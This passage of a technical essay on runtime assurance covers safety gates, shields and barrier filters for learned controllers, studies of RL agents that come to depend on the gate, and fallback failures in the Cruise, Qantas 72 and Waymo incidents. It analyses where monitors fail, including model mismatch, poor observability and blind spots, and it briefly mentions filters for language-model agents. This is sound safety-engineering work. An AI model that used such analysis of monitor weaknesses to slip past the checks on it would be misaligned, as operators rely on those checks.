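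Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Hook and colleagues, who argued that developers could get partial credit for whatever assurance they had already done on the complex function. The standard recommends against using RTA to make up for a badly designed complex function.

If the assessment in step 1 misses a hazard, even a perfect gate won't protect against it. For example, a drone's gate might keep it away from a town but do nothing about a power line in the area where it may fly. Sensors are a weak point in steps 3 and 4, because two satellite receivers that suffer the same interference can agree and both be wrong. The standard also doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software, and the five steps don't show that the aircraft will complete its mission.

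### A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built a demonstration based on the 2017 edition with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The company used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, and its partners included Stanford University and the Kestrel Institute. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the runway or taxiway centreline, and the steering followed that estimate. The gate had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily.

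Cofer describes four monitors. Three of them estimate the distance from the centreline without using the neural network:

- The satellite monitor adds up GPS velocity readings over time. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor works from measured acceleration and is the last resort, starting from the best recent estimate of the other two.

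The fourth checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. The gate uses this check to determine whether the aircraft can recover from a temporary slowdown or stop.

The inertial monitor can't stand in for long, because small errors in measured acceleration cause position errors that grow with the square of time. A constant sensor error of 0.01 metres per second squared (an invented figure) causes a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds. That is half a metre after 10 seconds, 4.5 metres after 30 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

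The gate has a mild fallback, SLOW, and a strong one, HALT. It chooses between these and NORMAL based on where it predicts the aircraft would stop. Under SLOW, the aircraft moves at a lower speed while the network keeps estimating the centreline. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter if the brakes work equally well, so the gate can wait longer before commanding HALT. In the meantime, the network's estimate may improve or the monitors' results may become more certain. The gate replaces only the speed command, and the aircraft keeps moving towards its destination.

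To test the gate, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and tested its steering at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. The team also used formal methods to generate the monitor selector and the component that issues speed commands, with proofs that both match their specifications.

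Cofer's slides report only qualitative results, without the number of runs, the failure rate or the rate of false interventions. Using a bad network is a good way to test whether the gate can intervene, but it gives little indication of how often the gate would interrupt a good network. SLOW should reduce unnecessary stops, but the demonstration doesn't measure by how much.

If the GPS estimate is accurate enough to justify overriding the network, the aircraft could perhaps steer by GPS and do without the network. The best argument for keeping the network is that a monitor can be much less accurate than a steering system. The monitor only has to detect that the aircraft is nearing the edge of the pavement, while the network has to keep it near the middle. This argument holds for a wide runway, but the difference in required accuracy shrinks as the pavement gets narrower.

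### What the FAA and EASA have published since 2025

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are still developing guidance on certifying machine learning, with an emphasis on validation, transparency and continuous monitoring, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) finds their approaches complementary but different. EASA writes general guidance first, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications.

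In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works with them, and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. These announcements don't settle how much credit a manufacturer would get for putting a monitor and a fallback around an unassured network.

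In the United States, the evidence about RTA comes more from research than from rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* describes a project that ran from 2021 to 2024 and assessed RTA among other ways to reduce the risk of machine learning. In FAA-sponsored research, Paul, Prince and colleagues used a runway alignment system to test a way of arguing for the safety of machine learning at level A. Their report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), is not FAA policy.

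Industry committees are also working on assuring the learned component itself. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) sets out plans for guidelines on developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, the committees aimed to publish the guidelines in June 2026. F3269 would still be useful alongside them, because ASTM says manufacturers can use RTA either instead of design-time assurance or together with it. A manufacturer with good evidence about its network would still want a fallback for conditions the evidence doesn't cover, though a better network should need it less often.

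## Shields and filters that correct single actions

ASTM F3269 and the Simplex architecture both describe a gate that hands control to another controller, often for many cycles. A gate can also correct a single action and leave the learned component in charge of the next one. The results it can achieve this way depend on what it is allowed to do to an action. Computer scientists first worked out this relationship for ordinary programs.

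### Halting, suppressing and inserting

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies the policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and halting it when it violates a policy. Halting is harsher than blocking because the program also loses all its later actions. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as showing that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property, such as "never send data over the network after reading the password file", forbids some event, and nothing the program does later can repair a violation.

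Many useful policies can be violated by one action and satisfied again by a later one. Suppose a bank requires every withdrawal from one account to have a matching deposit in another. The accounts don't balance after the withdrawal, but the deposit fixes that. A monitor that can only halt the program must either halt it at the withdrawal, so that no transfer ever goes through, or allow the withdrawal and risk a crash before the deposit.

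*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can halt the program, suppress an action, or insert one on the program's behalf. In the bank example, it suppresses the withdrawal and records it. If the program then makes the deposit, the monitor inserts the withdrawal and lets the deposit through. If the program crashes before the deposit, no money has moved. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. In their terms, substitution means suppressing one action and inserting another.

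Holding back an action works only if the program can continue without the action's result. If a program checks an account balance right after a withdrawal, the monitor has to return a made-up answer or let the withdrawal happen. The monitor also needs control over the events in its policy. Basin et al. separate actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. This distinction matters for policies with deadlines because a monitor cannot prevent time from passing.

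Machines that must produce an output at every step are even harder to correct. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) point out that a monitor for such hardware must output an acceptable value immediately, without halting the hardware, adding or removing time steps, or waiting to see what comes next. They call such a monitor a *shield*.

### A shield for a traffic light

Bloem and colleagues' example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. Two of its rules are that the lights must never both be green, and that both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Let p mean that an emergency vehicle is approaching, and let h and f mean that the controller has requested green for the highway and for the farm road. This shield enforces both rules:

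h′ = ¬p ∧ h

f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

The highway gets its green light unless an emergency vehicle is coming. The farm road gets one only if no emergency vehicle is coming and the controller did not request green for the highway. The controller may use timers, car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and may be too complicated to verify, but the shield includes none of this logic.

A third rule requires both lights to be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield needs memory to enforce this rule. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller requests green for both roads. The shield can keep the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which of these a correct controller would have chosen. If it assumes the wrong one, it may reject later outputs that are fine. Bloem and colleagues' shield therefore tracks both possibilities until later outputs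 rule one out.

They also let the shield differ from the controller for at most k consecutive steps after a violation. If the controller breaks a rule again within that period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's. For the traffic light, k = 1 was enough. Their tool built the shield in a fraction of a second, and the shield uses 41 logic gates and five one-bit memories.

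### From a safety rule to a list of safe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. They compute the shield before training starts:

1. Engineers write the safety rule in a formal language for sequences of events, and software translates it into an automaton, a machine whose states record how the system stands with respect to the rule.
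2. Engineers write a second automaton that models the environment. It can be coarse, but it must include everything the environment might do.
3. Software combines the two into a *safety game*. The environment chooses what happens, the system chooses actions, and the system loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state.
4. Software computes the *winning region* W, the set of states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does. It starts with all safe states and deletes each one from which every action might lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to delete.
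5. In each state the shield permits only the actions that lead to a state in W. If g is the current state, l the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows action a, the safe actions are {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has one strategy that works against every strategy of the environment, which is the condition in step 4.

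Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Both limits come from the game, which has 602 states, and were not written into the rule.

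### A boat above a waterfall

In a smaller game with invented numbers, a robot boat collects water samples on a river above a waterfall. The river is a grid with two lanes, bank and midstream, and four columns. A calm lake where the boat is always safe lies before column 1, and the waterfall comes just after column 4. Each turn, the boat rows one column upstream, crosses to the other lane, or drifts. The current then carries it downstream by 0 or 1 columns if it began the turn in the bank lane, or by 1 or 2 if it began in midstream. The boat must never go over the waterfall.

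The calculation takes three rounds:

- Round 1 deletes midstream column 4. Even if the boat rows upstream, a strong current carries it over the edge, and crossing or drifting is no better.
- Round 2 deletes midstream column 3. A boat that rows there can't fall this turn, but it may end up in midstream column 4, which round 1 deleted. If it crosses or drifts, it may fall at once.
- Round 3 deletes nothing. From midstream column 2 the boat can cross, and the current then leaves it in column 3 or 4 of the bank lane, where it can hold its position by rowing.

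The shield permits these actions:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank lane | row, drift, cross | row, drift | row, drift | row |
| Midstream | row, cross | cross | none | none |

A Simplex gate whose fallback always rows upstream would be stricter than the shield. Rowing doesn't reliably hold the boat's position in midstream, and two or three consecutive strong currents could carry it from column 2 over the edge, so the gate would have to keep the boat out of midstream. The shield permits two midstream squares because solving the game finds the best recovery from each square, whereas the gate tests one fixed recovery. A Simplex gate would do as well as the shield if its fallback first crossed to the bank and then rowed upstream, and solving the game is one way to find that fallback.

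Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, but only relative to the model. The shield must work in every environment the model allows. Suppose the strong current comes once in a hundred turns. If the boat drifts from midstream column 1, it lands in column 2 ninety-nine times in a hundred and can still cross from there. The shield forbids drifting every time, so nearly all of its interventions there are false interventions.

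A shield can use probabilities instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one for a slippery grid world with lava. The shield is based on the lowest achievable probability that the agent ever enters the lava, and the experiments compare shields with different thresholds. On the river, a threshold would let the designer accept a small, known risk in return for fewer interventions.

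### Offering a list or correcting the choice

A *preemptive* shield for the boat acts before the learned component decides. In midstream column 1, it offers "row" and "cross", and the learned component picks one. A *post-posed* shield acts after the decision and substitutes a safe action if the learned component chooses to drift.

A post-posed shield can be added to a finished controller that nobody can change, and the controller needs no information about the shield. However, the shield may choose a poor substitute. In Alshiekh and colleagues' basic design, it picks an arbitrary safe action, so if the controller chooses to go downstream, the boat might row back to the lake instead. They suggest that the learned controller submit a ranking, such as "drift, then cross, then row". The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action, which is "cross" if drifting is unsafe, and makes its own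 choice only if every action in the ranking is unsafe.

The ranking also helped with learning. In one experiment, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while another robot circled in the middle. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones found the best route, while learners that proposed a single action or received penalties settled for worse routes. In other tests, a simulated car with a shield learned faster than one without and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and left the score about the same. These are small simulated tasks, but they suggest that a correcting gate need not make the learned component less useful.

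A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions from the list of options before the learned component chooses, so it never rejects a proposal. This is convenient for the user, who never sees a correction, but the operator can't count interventions in a log. To measure its effect, the operator has to record which actions the shield removed and whether the learned component would have chosen them.

### Filters for continuous commands

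A boat with three actions suits a list. A steering angle or a speed can take any value, so the gate can also adjust a command slightly. The usual tool is a *control barrier function*, a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter lets h fall, but only at a rate that shrinks as h gets close to zero:

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses.

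Take a machine that moves along a line, with position x in metres and a commanded speed u in metres per second, so ẋ = u. It must not go past x = 10. With h = 10 − x, the rate of change of h is −u. If γ = 0.5, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5(10 − x).

At x = 8, the largest allowed command is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the learned component requests u = 3, the filter cuts the command to 1, not to 0. The machine keeps moving towards the limit and slows down as it gets closer.

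With several controls, the filter looks for the command nearest to the requested one that satisfies every condition. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write it as

u_act = argmin ‖u_NN − u‖, subject to BC_i(s, u) ≥ 0 for every i,

where u_NN is the learned component's command, s is the state, and each BC_i is a barrier condition. Suppose the machine can also move sideways and the learned component requests a speed of 3 forwards and 2 to the left. The filter returns 1 forwards and 2 to the left. A switch to a fallback that stops the machine would also cancel the leftward movement, which was never dangerous.

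A small correction can still cause a long delay. Suppose the learned component keeps outputting u = 3 from x = 8. Under the filter, the remaining distance after t seconds is 2e^(−0.5t), so the machine needs 4.6 seconds to reach x = 9.8. A plain switch that runs every 0.1 seconds, with stopping as the fallback, lets the machine travel at full speed and stops it at 9.8 after 0.6 seconds. If the machine had started farther back, the filter would have begun to slow it at x = 4, where the limit is 3.

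The difference comes mostly from γ. With γ = 5, the filter starts to act at x = 9.4, and the machine reaches 9.8 in about 0.7 seconds. But when the filter begins to act, the machine has to slow down at 15 metres per second squared, nearly twice as hard as a car brakes in an emergency, compared with 1.5 for γ = 0.5. A designer who wants gentler braking therefore has to let the filter act earlier. The plain switch is faster here only because ẋ = u assumes that the machine can stop instantly. For a heavy vehicle, h has to include the braking distance, or the filter will permit speeds at which the brakes can't stop it in time.

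#### Reachability and prediction

Finding a good h by hand is difficult, and reachability analysis computes one. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state s to failure, with a negative sign once failure has occurred. Pandya and colleagues define the safety value of a starting state s₀ as

V(s₀) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s_t)).

V is the smallest margin to failure the system will have if it does its best to stay away. With the best possible fallback, the recoverable states are those with V ≥ 0. In the earlier example of a vehicle 41 metres from a wall, V is 1 metre at first and about −2.2 metres after a tenth of a second of full acceleration, so the filter has to reject that command. Calculating V also gives the fallback, which is the policy that keeps the smallest margin as large as possible. Pandya and colleagues use reinforcement learning to approximate V and this fallback when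 they build filters for language-model agents.

Predictive filters simulate a recovery while the system runs, as Black-Box Simplex does. Hamilton and colleagues' gate for a simulated pendulum predicts the result of taking the proposed action for one step and then using the fallback for up to 100 more, about five seconds. The gate allows the action if the pendulum would stay within one radian of upright throughout.

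### Learners that come to rely on the gate

Developers can also leave a shield or filter on while a neural network trains. This makes training safer, but the network may come to rely on the corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues write that if the learner receives the reward for the substitute action, unsafe proposals can become part of its best strategy, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. They see no guarantee that penalizing each correction will stop the learner from proposing unsafe actions, so they keep the shield on after training.

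Hamilton and colleagues measured how often agents become dependent on the gate, meaning that they need it to behave safely and successfully. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 setups, and evaluated every agent 100 times with the gate and without it. The tasks were to keep a pendulum upright and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, starting 100 to 150 metres away and arriving at less than 0.2 metres per second. The docking gate enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

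They compared five ways of training:

- no gate;
- no gate, with a penalty for breaking a safety rule;
- a gate, with no penalty;
- a gate, with a penalty each time it intervened;
- a gate, with the learner trained on the gate's action in place of its own.

The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, which learns from the actions its current policy chooses. The gate here switched fully to a fallback, using a simulation to determine when.

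| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the gate | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

The two-dimensional docking agents clearly relied on the gate, and a penalty reduced that reliance without removing it. In three dimensions, agents that received the penalty did as well without the gate as with it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a gate always carries a risk of dependence, and that the random seed partly determines whether a particular agent becomes dependent.

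Success rates can hide an agent's dependence on the gate. In experiments with a different gate, which used a safe region defined in advance, the two-dimensional agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of runs with the gate and 83% without it. But without the gate they reached the dock by ignoring the speed limit, averaging 155 violations in runs that averaged 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty docked in 89% of runs without the gate and averaged about one violation.

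The penalty made an equally large difference while the gate was on. Agents trained without it triggered 242 interventions in an average run of 349 steps, while agents trained with it triggered about one in 710 steps. The penalised agents took twice as long to dock because they kept to the speed limit. An operator who finds 242 corrections per trip intolerable has a strong reason to switch the gate off, but the agents that need so many corrections are also the most dangerous without it. Penalising interventions during training gives operators less reason to switch the gate off and makes the agents less dangerous if they do, without any change to the gate. Some caution is needed, because penalties led to worse routes in Alshiekh and colleagues' grid experiment.

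Training on the gate's actions gave the worst results with PPO. The agents kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the gate, which intervened about 28 times, but failed after an average of 65 steps without it. In two-dimensional docking with the predefined safe region, the gate intervened at practically every step and no agent ever docked. Phan and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained pendulum controllers on replaced actions. But agents trained with SAC, an algorithm that puts more weight on trying new actions, balanced the pendulum equally well with and without the gate.

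SAC agents almost never docked under any setup, even with the gate, so the docking results provide little evidence about whether they depend on it. Hamilton and colleagues note that the docking rewards were designed with PPO in mind.

The study also compared full switches with minimal corrections. Agents trained under minimal corrections began to succeed earlier but needed more experience to reach a high score. Full switching with a predefined safe region eventually produced the best agents. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the switch leaving the learner alone until the last moment, so that it sees more varied situations, while a minimal correction keeps steering it away from the boundary. In the example of the machine approaching x = 10, the barrier filter likewise acted six metres before the limit, and the switch acted only 0.2 metres before it. A designer might therefore train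 with a switch and then install a gentler filter for the passengers, although the study didn't test that combination.

The paper's best all-round method used only a penalty for violations during training, with no gate. That is fine in a simulator, but on a real spacecraft each violation could be a collision, so the paper recommends using both a gate and a penalty there.

The more recent *Learning When to Act* (2026) found a benefit from using the gate with a penalty. It trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, since longer waits reduce communication. Without the gate and its penalty, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor drone. The cart and the drone also strayed further from their targets. Because the experiment removed the gate and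 the penalty together, it can't separate their effects. In another variant, with the waiting time fixed, the gate acted on 80.6% of the pendulum's steps, and the system did little more than run a standard linear controller at its shortest interval. A gate can keep such a system safe, but the learned component contributes very little.

### Wrong models, poor visibility and large state spaces

Every guarantee here depends on the model being correct. If heavy rain makes the midstream current carry the boat three columns instead of two, crossing from midstream column 2 can take the boat over the waterfall, even though crossing is the only action the shield permits there.

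In the game Alshiekh and colleagues use to construct a shield, the system wins automatically as soon as the environment does something the model ruled out, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. A shield built literally from that game would permit every action from then on, so the designer should have the mismatch raise an alarm or trigger a separate fallback.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents software that generates the model from the simulator with a single command, so the user doesn't have to write or even read the model. The software then computes the shield once, before training. Generating the model automatically removes a common source of mistakes in simulated worlds, but it doesn't work for a real environment, such as a river, which has no source code to generate a model from.

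Even with a correct model, the gate has to know what state the system is in. Suppose fog makes midstream column 2 look the same as column 4 of the bank lane. The only safe action is to cross in midstream and to row at the bank, so no action is safe in both places. Wan and colleagues prove a general limit for such cases:

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the risk that the gate approves a dangerous action, 1 − β is how often it must approve a useful one, and δ measures how well the observations tell the two states apart. In thick fog δ is 0. If the owner wants the boat to be able to cross at least 90% of the time when it is in midstream, β is 0.1, and the risk of approving a dangerous crossing at the bank is at least 90%. A better monitor can't lower that minimum, so the boat needs a better sensor or has to stay away from squares that it might confuse. The problem is likely to be common when a neural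 network supplies the observations. Zheng and colleagues warn that the network's errors carry over into the symbolic model that later checks rely on, and they want such components to report "unknown" when they are uncertain instead of passing on a guess as a fact.

Computation grows quickly with problem size. Bloem and colleagues' worst-case bound contains the factor 2^(2|R|), where |R| is the number of states in the combined automaton for the rules. With one four-state rule, the factor is 256. Adding a second four-state rule can raise |R| to 16 and the factor to about 4.3 billion. Grid-based reachability also scales poorly. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, and a spacecraft with three positions and three velocities needs a trillion. Neural network approximations scale better but don't come with a proof of safety, and in Pandya and colleagues'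 tests the learned monitor overestimated what its fallback could do.

Engineers can keep the calculation small by leaving out whatever the safety rule doesn't need. The *Seaquest* shield uses only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shields for their grids and the car in two seconds or less. Leaving out too much makes the shield stricter, because the model then has to allow for more possibilities in each state. If the designer of the boat's shield merges the two lanes to halve the number of squares, the current in every column may be anything from 0 to 2. The calculation then deletes columns 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, and the shield never lets the boat leave the lake.

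## When the fallback action is itself harmful

When a gate's model or its estimate of the current state is wrong, the fallback can cause harm that the learned component would not have caused. A fallback can also cause harm because engineers left a hazard out of their analysis, or because many vehicles perform it at once.

### Cruise: pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a junction in San Francisco next to a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with its left front wheel,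 and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact with her underneath.

A twentieth of a second later, the taxi started moving again. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and she survived with severe injuries. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's regulator, gives the same distance. The taxi could have dragged her up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel spin, and the software responded to the wheel slip by stopping the car.

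Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent traced the pull-over to three errors: the system was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a test that only checked the parts against their specifications might have found nothing wrong.

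Plain blocking would have been much better here. If the taxi had stayed still after the impact, the woman would still have been trapped, but not dragged. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for them would have been justified. Cruise later recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary.

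Cruise had a reason to want its cars out of the road. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) had complained to the same regulator that in most of the early incidents, Cruise cars failed in traffic lanes and field staff had to retrieve them. Koopman raises the possibility that criticism of such strandings influenced the design. If he is right, availability pressure changed the fallback from stopping to moving, rather than making anyone switch the gate off. Moving was more convenient for other drivers but more dangerous after a collision.

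### Qantas Flight 72: lowering the nose on bad data

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which a wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, and the usual remedy is to lower the nose. On 7 October 2008, the flight control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 lowered the nose twice while the aircraft was cruising normally at 37,000 feet. The first command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

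The aircraft had no learned component, and its computers ran conventional software that had gone through certification. They received the angle of attack from three separate units and compared the values:

1. If all three values agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.

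This check was a small gate whose fallback was the remembered value. It worked well against a single false reading, or "spike". But unit 1 produced many spikes, and two that came 1.2 seconds apart could defeat the check because the second arrived just as the computers stopped using the remembered value. The flaw was in the rule for ending the substitution. A Simplex gate that returns control too early has a similar weakness.

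The designers had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit would do. Units 2 and 3 worked correctly throughout the flight, so the aircraft had enough information to reject the bad data.

On this flight, it would have been better to refuse the change and hold the aircraft's attitude for a few seconds, but in a real stall the same refusal could lead to the loss of the aircraft. The ATSB found this to be the only case in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s in which the flaw led to a pitch-down, so removing the protection to prevent it would probably have done more harm than good. The accident should still affect how one weighs false interventions. They mostly waste minutes when the system is a coding agent, but this one lasted under two seconds and seriously injured 12 people.

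### Waymo: hundreds of stopped cars in a power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes the car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions long enough to add to the congestion.

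In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo points out that some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing, records at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car.

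Some of the stops affected emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stalled car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. An emergency dispatch employee spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that city staff don't keep these records to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

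The design worked as long as requests were rare and came at different times. In an invented example, twenty remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. During a blackout, each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving. With 300 cars, the workers receive just under 30 requests a minute, and waits are short. With 800 cars, the queue grows until only 400 are moving, because 400 moving cars produce the 40 requests a minute that the workers can answer. The other 400 are standing still, for about ten minutes each time. Adding cars beyond the first 400 or so only increases the number standing still.

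Plain blocking would not have helped, because the cars were already doing nearly that. They refused to cross until a person approved, and took no substitute action in the meantime. Pulling over might have been a better fallback, although that manoeuvre did so much harm in the Cruise case. Crossing without confirmation might also have been better, at some risk of a collision. Waymo has since enabled its cars to receive warnings of regional power outages, so that they make fewer requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

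### Shared causes of failure

Engineers often justify a backup by multiplying failure probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose each of two safeguards fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often. Removing the shared cause then helps much more than making each safeguard more reliable.

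The San Francisco power cut turned off traffic lights across the city, so hundreds of cars needed the same remote staff at once. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the same outage also cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities and knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests, so lost connections may have played only a small part.

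The power cut also made each stopped car more harmful. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more, so a blocked street was more likely to delay someone who urgently needed help. An estimate based on a normal Saturday would have understated the harm from even one stopped car that evening.

### Keeping the car safe but losing the mission

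A fallback can also avoid every collision and still fail to give the user what they wanted. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated car whose route planner issues faulty commands. The planner may skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area, or choose a route that uses too much fuel. These routes can all be safe to drive, so a gate that checks only for danger on the road accepts them.

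Their gate checks two sets of states. S_p contains the states in which the car itself is safe, judged by its distance from other vehicles, the time to a possible collision, and its distance from the edge of the road. S_m contains the states from which it can still complete its mission. The monitor predicts the car's state x and its mission progress z for the next H steps, and accepts a command only if

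(x, z) stays in S_p ∩ S_m at every predicted step.

This extends the idea of a recoverable state from the vehicle to its mission. Suppose the car has fuel for 10 kilometres and needs 6 to pass its checkpoint and reach its goal. The planner proposes a 5-kilometre detour that brings the car no closer to either. The detour is safe, but it leaves the car with fuel for only 5 of the 6 kilometres it still needs. No fallback can fix that, so the gate has to reject the detour before the car takes it.

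When the monitor rejects a command, the fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Tsai and Hariri ran each version of the gate 108 times, with three checkpoint layouts and varying traffic. These are the average results for four of the six versions:

| What the gate checks | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Danger on the road (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
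| Current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicted safety and mission state | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The margins of error on the completion rates are eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement to 73% is much larger than chance would explain. A pretrained neural network also did better with the mission-level gate, completing 75% of its missions, compared with 25% with the Simplex gate and 28% with no gate, in 36 runs each.

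The gate that checked only the current mission state intervened 30 times per run, often after the mission was already in serious trouble, and did not increase mission completion compared with having no gate. Looking further ahead made the new gate intervene less and complete more missions. It used the fallback about 17 times per run and completed 52% of missions when predicting one step ahead, compared with five times and 72% when predicting four steps ahead.

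Tsai and Hariri also measured false interventions in runs without faults. The gate rejected 1% of good commands when it looked one step ahead, 8% at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This unevenness may be mostly noise, because the completion rates for these runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting.

The fallback was the weak part of the system. It had activated in all 30 of the failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, and 24 of those runs included a failure of the car's own safety, not just its mission. Most of the failures happened in dense traffic, where a car that can only keep its lane and slow down has few options.

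None of the six versions simply refused a command, and a moving car has to do something while it waits for another command. Letting the planner try again looks more promising than refusing. The fallback could keep the car in its lane for a few seconds to give the planner time to search for a better route. Tsai and Hariri recommend adding this kind of replanning, along with stronger recovery control.

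### What a proof of safety leaves open

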